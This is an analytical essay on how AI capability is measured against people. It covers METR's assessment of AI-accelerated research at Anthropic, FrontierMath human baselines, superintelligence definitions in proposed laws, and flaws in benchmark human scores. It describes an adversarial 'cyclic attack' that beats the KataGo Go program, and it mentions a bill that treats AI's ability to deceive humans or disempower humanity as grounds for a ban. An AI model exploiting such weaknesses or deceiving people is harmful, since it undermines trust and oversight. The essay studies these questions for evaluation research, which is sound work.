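Anthropic also said it would embed evaluators from several outside organizations. One outside evaluator, METR, was already there. The Berkeley nonprofit, which tests advanced AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

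METR published the results on November 5 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. However, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

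The main public evidence is a composite score, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. This supposedly direct measure of an effect largely tracks benchmark scores over time, and METR listed among the problems the growing number of tests on which models score near the maximum.

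It is also hard to show what caused the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models such as o1. Nobody attributed that to AI doing research, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same boost from reasoning training later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the claim of a speedup in 2024, finding a 90% acceleration in the best scores that April. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI explains most of the acceleration now.

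Readers can't check that judgment, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. It removed estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, forecasts and, as Cotra notes, METR's reasons for attributing the speedup to AI. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits computing power between capabilities and safety, so METR could not verify that part of the September figures.

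### Replies from supporters of the human range

Supporters of the human range can reply that effects appear too late. An expert quoted in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* observes that economic statistics describe what happened some months ago. METR's own work has the same problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published almost four months after July 15, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on that date was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The delay would be much worse for a sudden harm such as a biological attack, because the effect could be measured only after the attack had happened.

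This reply works against relying on effects alone, but not against Kulveit and colleagues, because developers can run team trials before release. It also assumes that test scores would give an earlier warning, which they can do only while the tests still register improvement. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

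Access is the next problem. Anyone can give a public model and a group of volunteers the same questions, but only Anthropic can let someone read its internal records. The company's public statements were a poor substitute. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

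That is a serious objection to METR's current kind of assessment, but it favors the human range less than it seems to. The strongest models are often unreleased, and outsiders can't test those either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest that its rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump, but that its internal models rule this out. A government could also require access. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends tracking several measures, since none is sufficient alone, and suggests that companies could share the most sensitive ones only with governments or auditors.

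The best reply is that measuring an effect usually requires a human comparison too. Saying that AI makes researchers four times as productive means comparing them with the same researchers working without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this kind of claim to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour. Kulveit and colleagues' team tests also need people working without the AI for comparison, as did a randomized trial of novices in a biology laboratory. Pretraining loss is unusual among the measures now under discussion because it needs no human comparison.

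No company runs a copy of itself without AI, so researchers have to estimate what the staff would have done, and their estimates vary widely. In a survey METR published in May 2026, people said AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. Such surveys can be poor evidence. The same month, METR criticized a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Kwa (2026) started instead from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. This does not necessarily mean they did eight times as much research. In all of Kwa's economic models, a researcher's output more than doubles if the code is as good as before, though others at METR disagree.

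Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, estimated the gain from the overall pace of progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside computing power, so doubling the total pace might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

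pace of discovery = √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same compute, doubling the speed of discovery takes 4 times the labor, and tripling it takes 9 times. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10, because researchers who work faster use up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the 12 or so that Anthropic staff informally report. But Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and a different assumption about how much labor matters would change it a lot.

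Measuring AI's effects still requires a human comparison, so it doesn't let evaluators do without human baselines. This doesn't show that they need percentiles, because they can compare researchers with and without AI without placing the model in the human range. Measuring effects also doesn't answer the objection in *The Relativity of AGI*, which applies to "twice as fast" as much as to "human level". METR's figure, for example, was 1.9 with Anthropic's models and 1.4 with everyone's, and it means little without specifying the models, tasks and earlier period it refers to.

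## What counts as exceeding people

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had reached the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. The essay *Superhuman?* describes a later analysis that put GPT-4 in the 69th percentile of all test-takers and the 48th percentile of those who passed. People generally have to pass to practice law, so the last figure is the closest to a comparison with lawyers, and it puts GPT-4 slightly below average. The results differ from OpenAI's because the analysis used a different method and a different reference group.

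Anyone who calls an AI superhuman has to decide which people to compare it with, on how many tasks, at what speed and cost, with what tools, and whether to judge it by its typical or its worst performance.

### Which people, and how many tasks

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores, and Google's solved five of the six problems. Neither got full marks, but five students did, according to The Express Tribune's *Human mathematicians best AI in competition* (2025). The same scores therefore put the systems far ahead of ordinary adults, level with gold medalists, and behind the top students.

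Comparing AI with a committee instead of individuals can also reverse the result. Suppose four mathematicians each score 80% in their own field and 10% in the other three, for an average of 27.5%. A model that scores 50% in every field beats each of them overall. But it loses to the specialist in each field, and the four working together would score 80%.

The largest possible committee is all of humanity. No model can clearly beat it on a test like GPQA Diamond, because people wrote the answers and so somebody already knows each one. AI can show that it exceeds humanity as a whole only on problems that nobody had solved, such as the theorems it has recently proved. Even a new proof shows only that AI found it first, since people might have found it later.

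*Superhuman?* describes three standards, which differ in how many tasks a machine must do better than people. The strictest requires it to do any task better than a human. The second requires it to beat the average expert at every task in some jobs, and the third requires it to beat the average expert at a single, clearly defined task. When GPT-4 was still among the best models, the essay judged that AI had probably met the single-task standard in parts of medicine, law and writing, but had not met the whole-job standard for any job. A model that beats the average expert at 19 of a job's 20 tasks meets the single-task standard for those 19, but not the whole-job standard.

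### Quality, speed, cost and tools

The conditions of a test can favor one side. *Superhuman?* describes a study in which actors playing patients exchanged text messages with either a primary care doctor or a Google medical language model. Doctors who rated the conversations preferred the AI on 28 of 32 measures and considered the two equal on the other four. The actors preferred it on 24 of 26. But typing suits a language model, while doctors are used to seeing and examining their patients. The result supports a claim about text consultations, and the doctors might have won if the test had included a physical examination.

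Whether an AI exceeds people also depends on what it costs. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, while crowd workers averaged about 64% on a similar set. To get that score, o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, at about $3,000 per puzzle. A person costs about $5 per puzzle. o3 was more accurate than the average crowd worker, but far too expensive to use in place of one. A high price is less reassuring when the ability is dangerous, because a government or a wealthy criminal group might pay it, and AI prices tend to fall.

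### The FrontierMath contest

A 2025 contest shows how much these choices can matter. FrontierMath consists of several hundred original math problems whose answers a computer can check. Its creator, Epoch AI, invited about 40 people to MIT, some exceptional undergraduates and others specialists with graduate training. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that they worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside their team for help. The top three teams won prizes of $400 to $1,000, and everyone else received $150.

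The AI competitor was o4-mini-medium, an OpenAI model that solved five problems, or 22%. Whether it beat the humans depends on how their results are combined:

| Human score | People | o4-mini-medium | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 22% | AI |
| Best team | About 26% | 22% | People |
| Problems solved by any team | 35% | 22% | People |
| Average team, adjusted for difficulty | 30% | 37% | AI |
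| Any team, adjusted for difficulty | 52% | 37% | People |

The differences in the first three rows are small. The average team solved between four and five problems, the best team solved six, and all the teams together solved eight. o4-mini solved one fewer than the best team, and at least one team also solved each problem that it did.

The average and the combined score are both unfair comparisons. Sixteen of the problems were advanced problems from four fields, and no team had specialists in all four, so the average probably underrates a well-chosen team. The combined score counts up to eight human attempts at each problem, while the model had one. Epoch AI therefore estimated human performance in the contest at around 20–30%, so it is unclear whether the model, which scored 22%, did better than people.

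AI scores also rise with more attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found in October 2025 that models had together solved 57% of the benchmark, counting every problem that at least one model solved on at least one run. This is only roughly comparable to the combined human score, because the models had many more attempts than the eight teams and faced a different mix of problems. Still, a comparison that counts the best of many human attempts should do the same for AI.

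The last two rows are estimates of how people would do on the whole benchmark. Research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of FrontierMath, so Epoch AI reweighted the scores to match the benchmark's mix, which gave its estimate of a 30–50% human baseline. The same adjustment gives o4-mini 37%, but its actual score on the full benchmark was 19%. Epoch AI suspects that the contest's easier problems were unusually easy for their level. If the adjustment inflated the human scores by the same proportion, they would be about 15% and 27%, so the 30–50% estimate doesn't deserve much weight.

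The time limit probably hurt the people more than the model. A team had at most 22.5 person-hours for 23 problems, or less than one person-hour each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem. A longer contest might have reversed the result for the average team.

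Epoch AI also chose problems that required little background or matched what the participants knew, because it wanted to test reasoning. It thought AI was very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark if AI's breadth of knowledge counted as an advantage. That breadth should count if the comparison is meant to test whether a model can answer questions across mathematics, but not if it is meant to test whether the model reasons better than a specialist.

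AI scores are now far above all of these human figures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set of problems and 88% on an extra set of especially difficult ones, according to Epoch AI results reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released stronger models. Whether to use the average team's score or the combined score as the human baseline mattered when AI scored 22%, but it no longer does. No one has yet tested how AI compares with specialists who have several days for each problem.

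Fable 5's score comes from a June 2026 version of the test, in which Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of the problems. If the 23 contest problems had the same error rate, about ten were affected, which is a lot when a single answer separated the model from the best team.

### How the best human score depends on sample size

"Better than everyone tested" sounds like a fixed standard, but it gets harder to meet as more people take the test. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so that about two-thirds of people score between 40 and 60. The expected best score among n people, measured in standard deviations above the average, is:

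E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of people who score below x. The formula multiplies each possible top score by the likelihood that one person gets it and the other n − 1 score lower. It gives about 1.5 for 10 people, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

Now suppose an AI scores 70 on this test. About 2.3% of the population would do better. If q is the share of people who would do better, the chance that a random sample of n people includes none of them is (1 − q)^n:

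| People tested | Expected best human score | Chance that the AI beats everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 79% |
| 100 | 75 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 82 | Almost zero |

A developer could make a model look superhuman by comparing it with only a few people. Even if a model beats everyone in a large sample, many people outside the sample may still score higher. On average, a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the population would score above the best person in a random sample of n people, however scores are distributed. For a sample of 1,000 drawn from the whole world, that is about eight million people.

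The same thing happens with the combined score in the FrontierMath contest. Sixteen teams would probably have solved more than 35% of the problems between them, even if no team was better than the original eight. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile, which avoids this problem. But estimating it takes far more than 100 people, since only about one person in a sample of 100 would be above it.

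For comparisons with the very best people, choosing the right participants works better than testing more of them. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 random adults is expected to be 3.2 standard deviations above the average, while anyone from the top 1 in 10,000 is at least 3.7 above it. Ten such people would be a tougher comparison than 1,000 random adults, if researchers can identify them before the test.

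### Average and worst-case performance

A system can be better than everyone on average and still lose to an amateur who knows its weaknesses. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, is far better than any person in ordinary play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games by exploiting KataGo's weaknesses rather than by playing Go well. In its best-known attack, the *cyclic attack*, it lures KataGo into forming a loop of connected stones. KataGo wrongly treats the loop as safe, fails to defend it, and loses the whole group.

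The trick doesn't require a computer's precision, since one of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned to do it without a computer's help and won convincingly against several top Go programs. More search didn't reliably protect KataGo. The attacking program could still win when KataGo ran 10 million steps of search per move.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested whether this worked. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against a December 2023 version of KataGo that ran 4,096 steps of search per move. The developer then added positions from that attack. Another attacker, which used a larger and more oblong loop, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 steps per move. People could easily handle the positions that led to these defeats.

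The repairs helped, since the newer attacks won less often than the original had, and the paper suggests that training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. The researchers also tried a different kind of neural network, but new attacks beat that too. As of 2024, KataGo was superhuman against opponents who played normally, but not against opponents who had trained to exploit it.

In the forum discussion *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”*, one participant proposes reporting both facts by giving two results for each system: the highest-ranked person it beats more than 40% of the time, and the lowest-ranked person who beats it more than 60% of the time. The exact percentages are arbitrary. For a modern chess engine, the first result would be the world champion and the second would be nobody. For the Go programs that the researcher beat by hand, the first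 would be a top professional, but the second could be an amateur. When the two results are far apart, the system probably has a weakness that opponents can exploit.

An average win rate also depends on the opponents. A program might lose only 5% of its games. Opponents can do little to exploit those losses if they are bad luck, but if they all come from one kind of position that an opponent can steer the game into, the program may start losing most of its games as soon as the method becomes public.

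The kind of performance that matters depends on the AI's task. A system that guards a computer network needs good worst-case performance, because attackers will look for its weakest point. An attacking system can choose its target and try many times, so one success may be enough. An alarm for dangerous abilities should therefore measure a system's best performance. Weaknesses like KataGo's are a reason not to rely on a system, but not evidence that it is harmless.

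### Definitions for policy

The drafters of a law or treaty on superintelligence have to make these choices for systems that may not exist yet. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition requires a large margin on almost every task, but doesn't specify how large, or whether "human" means a typical person or the best one.

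In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement's conditions for lifting the ban, which are broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The statement's definition is clearer than Bostrom's about which people the AI must outperform, but it is so demanding that a developer could meet it only after building the system the ban is meant to prevent.

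Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed their own ban in September 2026, and its scope changed within weeks. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said the bill would stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control". Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill as introduced applies to a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It also applies to any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

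The early wording could cover a system no better than an ordinary person, which many researchers would call AGI rather than superintelligence. Today's best models might already meet it. The later wording is stricter, but "most" depends on how someone divides the tasks. If AI is ahead on four tasks out of ten, it does not beat people on most of them, but splitting each of those four into three smaller tasks would put it ahead on 12 out of 18.

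The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics. These include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Another is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that this would outlaw existing models, since the sponsors say that current AI can automate research to build smarter AI. This is plausible if automating part of the research is enough. If the law means the whole process, Anthropic's figures from August suggest that its models did not yet qualify, since none of the work was fully autonomous. Developers would need to know which meaning applies, because the penalties include up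 to 20 years in prison.

The bill's pause on "advanced" AI has a much clearer boundary. It covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and an inspector could calculate the total from a company's records. The choice of threshold is still a matter of judgment. A 2025 Senate bill sets it ten times higher, at more than 10²⁶, according to Congress Docket. Computing power is also only an indirect sign of ability, because better training methods could produce a more capable model with fewer operations.

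The US government has begun to call all AI "super intelligence". On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with the new term (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He had said earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. The US standards agency, NIST, uses the new name for its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), but Giella (2026) found that some agencies still say "AI" (*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

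These definitions differ greatly in how easily anyone could test them:

| Definition | Which people | Could it be tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Humans in general | Only after someone chooses a margin and a list of domains |
| October 2025 statement | All humans | Easy to disprove, but almost impossible to confirm |
| Sanders–Casar bill: better in most tasks | Not specified | Yes, after someone chooses the people and tasks |
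| Sanders–Casar bill: able to disempower humanity | None | Only indirectly |
| Sanders–Casar bill: 10²⁵ operations | None | Yes, from training records |
| US order | None | Yes, but it includes all AI |

Evaluators could disprove a claim that AI outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks by finding a few kinds of task that some people still do better, but to confirm it they would need to compare the AI with the best people in every field. They cannot safely test whether a system could overthrow a government by letting it try, so they would have to test separate skills, such as hacking and persuasion, and judge what the system could do with all of them.

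The bill's "most domains or tasks" would be easier to turn into a test than the other definitions that compare AI with people. The AI department the bill would create could publish a list of tasks, name a group of specialists for each, and set the conditions and the margin by which AI must win. It would also have to decide how to treat tasks where the result is too close to call. OpenAI's proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability would require similar decisions if regulators expressed them as human scores.

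## Whether human and AI scores on the same test can be compared

A department that lists tasks and names specialists for each would still need to know how well those specialists do, and the published human scores are often flimsy. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists 23 of them, from 17 benchmarks. Some come from large groups of crowd workers. Others come from a handful of people, or from nobody:

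| Benchmark | Human score | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 89.8% | The designers' estimate |
| MATH, competition problems | 90% | One three-time olympiad gold medalist |
| MATH | 40% | One computer science PhD student |
| VPCT, physics puzzles in pictures | 100% | Three volunteers |
| SimpleBench, trick questions | 83.7% | Nine people without special training |
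| OSWorld, tasks on a computer | 72.4% | Computer science students who did not know the software |
| PRBench Finance | 79.6% | How often human experts agreed with each other |

The last figure isn't a test score. The Policy Lab warns that time limits, pay and access to tools also vary widely between these studies. It cites a 2025 review by Wei and others, which found that existing human baselines were not rigorous or well documented enough to support comparisons with AI.

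### Specialist scores on GPQA, MMLU and MATH

David Rein and colleagues' experts scored 81.2% on GPQA Diamond, while OpenAI's PhDs scored 69.7% on the same questions. Much of the gap probably comes from how Rein and colleagues chose the questions. They had experts and non-experts try 546 questions, and kept for Diamond those that the experts agreed on and most non-experts missed. They then calculated the 81.2% from the expert answers they had used to choose the questions.

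Suppose two experts each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and a test designer keeps only the questions that both get right. About 49 out of 100 questions would remain. The two experts would score 100% on those, but if luck alone decided which ones they got right, a third expert of equal ability would still score about 70%. The PhDs OpenAI tested had no part in choosing the questions, so their score of 69.7% may be the fairer estimate. But OpenAI's announcement did not say how many people took the test or how long they had. If only one person answered each question, the margin of error would be about 6 points in either direction.

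The disputed 65% figure in the original GPQA paper is the experts' score on the unfiltered set of 546 questions, where non-experts scored 34%. The non-experts spent more than 30 minutes on a typical question, with full access to the web, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. The experts' score rises to 74% if mistakes they recognized afterward don't count against them. Experts therefore have four published scores on GPQA, and a model that scores 75% beats three of them.

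MMLU's expert score of 89.8% is an estimate. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who released the test in 2020, used 95th-percentile scores from the real exams behind the questions, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exam, and made an educated guess where they could find no figure. Almost nobody could score 89.8% overall, because it would take near-top marks in medicine, law and dozens of other subjects. The figure is closer to the score of a committee with one specialist per subject, but the Policy Lab lists it under individual domain experts. The only people who took the test were crowd workers, who scored 34.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

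Hendrycks et al. gave six university students 20 problems from MATH to solve by hand in an hour, an average of three minutes per problem. A PhD student who did not especially like mathematics solved eight, an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist solved 18, and the other four solved between 13 and 18. With so few problems, 18 correct answers are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The medalist missed both problems because of arithmetic slips, so the 90% score reflects careful calculation under time pressure more than the limit of human mathematical ability.

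The Policy Lab compares these two human scores, which cover problems of every difficulty, with AI scores on only the hardest of MATH's five levels. The same people would presumably have done worse on the hardest level and better with more time, so it is hard to know whether their scores are too high or too low for a fair comparison.

### What researchers found behind SQuAD and SuperGLUE

Early language tests had many more participants, but that did not make their human scores reliable. By 2023 the best systems had passed the human score on six of SuperGLUE's ten parts (eight tasks and two diagnostic sets). A 2023 paper on natural language understanding (NLU) by Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how researchers had produced the human scores.

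On almost every task, people and systems answered different sets of questions. The systems took the full test, while people often answered a random sample of 100 questions. For BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, that sample was only 3% of the test. People scored 89.0% on BoolQ, and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. But a score of 89% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points, so people might have been ahead on the full test.

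Workers' pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Pay was lowest on ReCoRD, a reading task, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low wages help explain why systems were so far ahead of people there. For MultiRC, another reading task, the pay is unknown, and people chose wrongly between true and false 18.2% of the time. SQuAD's workers earned $9 an hour and were advised to complete five questions in two minutes.

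The first version of SQuAD also scored people by how well their answers matched other people's. Several workers marked the phrase in a passage that answered the question, and the researchers treated one worker's phrase as the human answer and the others' as the correct ones. If one person marked "1997" and the rest marked "in May 1997", the first lost the point on exact matching, even though everyone had understood the passage. A system trained on tens of thousands of such examples can learn which phrase workers usually choose. The best system beat people by 8.3 points on exact matching, and some of that lead may come from predicting where workers' phrases end.

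Some of the official answers were wrong. One passage described shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key marked "yes" for whether it was bad to wash your hair with shower gel. In a science question about what changes an object's motion, the key marked "mass of the object" as true and "the object's mass" as false.

Errors in the answer key can give a system a superhuman score even if it understands less than a person does. Suppose the key is wrong on five questions out of 100. A person who understands everything will score 95. A system that misses two of the other 95 questions but has learned to repeat four of the key's errors will score 97. This can happen because the training examples often contain the same errors and patterns as the test. Some systems could judge whether one sentence followed from another without seeing the first sentence, because the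 crowd workers who wrote the examples tended to use words like "not" in contradictions.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that these conditions limited people and helped systems. That seems right on balance, but some of the choices helped people. For six of SuperGLUE's parts, the researchers admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median in a practice round, then took a majority vote among five of them. The majority vote of five fairly good workers will usually beat each of them alone, so those human scores are probably too high for an individual. Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that language models were superhuman, but they couldn't show that people were still better.

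The top-ranked systems had also trained specifically for these tests. ChatGPT, which had not, scored 58.0% on COPA, a task about choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event, while people scored 100%. Today's general models are far stronger, so the dispute over who led in 2023 is mostly of historical interest. But any chart that shows when AI passed people on these tests still uses the flawed human scores.

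Declerck and colleagues want researchers to publish each participant's answers, not just a combined score. Placing AI within the human range also requires those answers, because a majority vote or an average hides how much people differ.

### Doctors without their usual aids

In 2025, Microsoft reported that an AI system was four times as accurate as experienced doctors at diagnosing difficult cases. The test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI started with a short description of a patient, then chose which questions to ask and which tests to order before making a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper had the full case file and gave out each finding only when asked. This is closer to a real consultation than a multiple-choice exam that provides every relevant fact at the start.

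Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has an ordinary language model work in steps, such as proposing diagnoses and checking whether a test is worth its price. Using OpenAI's o3, it diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, while 21 practicing doctors from the US and UK averaged 20%. The tests and visits it ordered also cost about 20% less than the doctors', and a more expensive setting raised its accuracy to 85.5%.

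The doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI. In announcing the study, Microsoft acknowledged that doctors might normally use such aids, but said it had excluded them to allow a fair comparison with raw human performance. Banning search engines also kept the doctors from looking up the diagnoses, which the journal publishes with its cases.

But comparing "raw performance" favors the language model, which has already absorbed a large part of the medical literature in training, while a doctor has to look up a rare disease. The doctors were also generalists, and the journal selects cases that are hard even for specialists. In practice, a family doctor who suspected something unusual would refer the patient to a specialist. The result is good evidence that the system beats an unaided generalist at solving medical puzzles, but much weaker evidence about how it compares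 with a hospital. If a regulator used 20% as the human baseline for diagnosis, almost any decent model would look superhuman.

Allowing the aids would have created a different problem, because the test would have measured search skills, and perhaps nothing else, since the cases were already published. A better design would use new, unpublished cases and let the doctors use whatever they have at work.

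### Whether the test measures the same ability

The same score can mean different things for a person and a model, even with a large and well-paid human sample, equal conditions and a correct answer key. Construct validity depends on who takes the test. A medical licensing exam works reasonably well for people because anyone who has learned enough to pass has usually learned a lot of medicine that the exam leaves out. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* explains that this may not hold for AI, because a model has an enormous memory and might pass by methods that no student could use.

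The simplest of these methods is remembering the questions. Researchers use the term *contamination* for test questions or answers appearing in a model's training data. Declerck and colleagues report that BART, an older model, answered 76% of the questions correctly on the trivia test WebQuestions, but less than 2% of those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training.

Keeping the questions secret solves only part of the problem. A model that has never seen a question may have seen hundreds like it, and can adapt their answers without having the general ability that the question is meant to test. Melanie Mitchell compares this risk to Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official inquiry judged the horse's abilities genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know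 the answer or was out of sight, because the horse had been reading tiny changes in people's faces. Asking more arithmetic questions in the usual way would not have revealed this, since Hans would have kept getting them right.

Mitchell's group looked for something similar in AI models with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver works out how one colored grid turns into another. Each puzzle depends on a simple concept such as inside and outside. The group asked people and three reasoning models, including o3, for the finished grid and the rule behind it. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the remaining cases, the models' rule was either wrong or happened to fit the examples without capturing the concept.

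If a person and a model each solved 80 puzzles out of 100, their scores would be equal, but the person would have found the intended rule in about 72 cases and the model in about 56. One possible reason is that the models received each grid as rows of digits, with 1 for blue and 2 for red, so they could find patterns in the numbers that no one looking at colors would notice. A stated rule is imperfect evidence of how a person or model solved a puzzle, but the gap is large enough to make the grid scores hard to compare.

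### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a precise version of this requirement, which they developed to check whether a test treats groups of people fairly. A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if test-takers of equal ability get the same expected score whichever group they belong to:

E(score | ability = θ, person) = E(score | ability = θ, model), for every level of ability θ

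Suppose a person and a model are equally good at reasoning, and each solves 60% of questions that are new to them. Both take a reasoning test with 100 questions. All of the questions are new to the person, whose expected score is 60. But 40 of them were in the model's training data, and the model gets 95% of those right, so its expected score is 0.95 × 40 + 0.60 × 60 = 74.

The 14-point difference has nothing to do with reasoning. If the 99th percentile of human scores is 80, this kind of model would reach it while solving only 70% of new questions (38 + 0.70 × 60 = 80), so an alarm set at that percentile would go off too early.

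The bias can also lower the score. Suppose the model has seen none of the questions, but 20 of them include a diagram that it reads badly, and it solves only 30% of those and 60% of the other 80. Its expected score is 0.30 × 20 + 0.60 × 80 = 54. The alarm would then go off too late, and a small improvement in reading diagrams could raise the score sharply without any change in reasoning.

Psychologists find unfair test questions by matching people from two groups on overall score and checking whether one group still does much worse on a particular question. Evaluators could do the same with people and models. If a person and a model both score 60 overall but the model nearly always fails the questions with diagrams, those questions probably measure something different in the model than in the person. Evaluators could drop them or report them separately.

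This method works only if most of the questions are fair. If a model has seen the entire test, every question becomes easier for it and none stands out. Psychologists also usually have hundreds of people in each group, whereas a regulator may want to judge a single new model. Running that model 500 times doesn't produce 500 independent test-takers, because all the runs share the same training and blind spots. Evaluators can get around some of this by changing the questions, as Mitchell and Martha Lewis did when they shuffled the alphabet. If a change lowers the model's score but doesn't affect people's, the original scores were not comparable.

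### How human tests can underrate machines

Most of the problems so far make AI look too good. The psychologist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argues that unfair tests can also make machines look worse or stranger than they are. Firestone uses a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, the knowledge or ability someone has, and *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. An evaluator who sees a low score has to rule out other explanations for the poor performance before concluding that the ability is missing.

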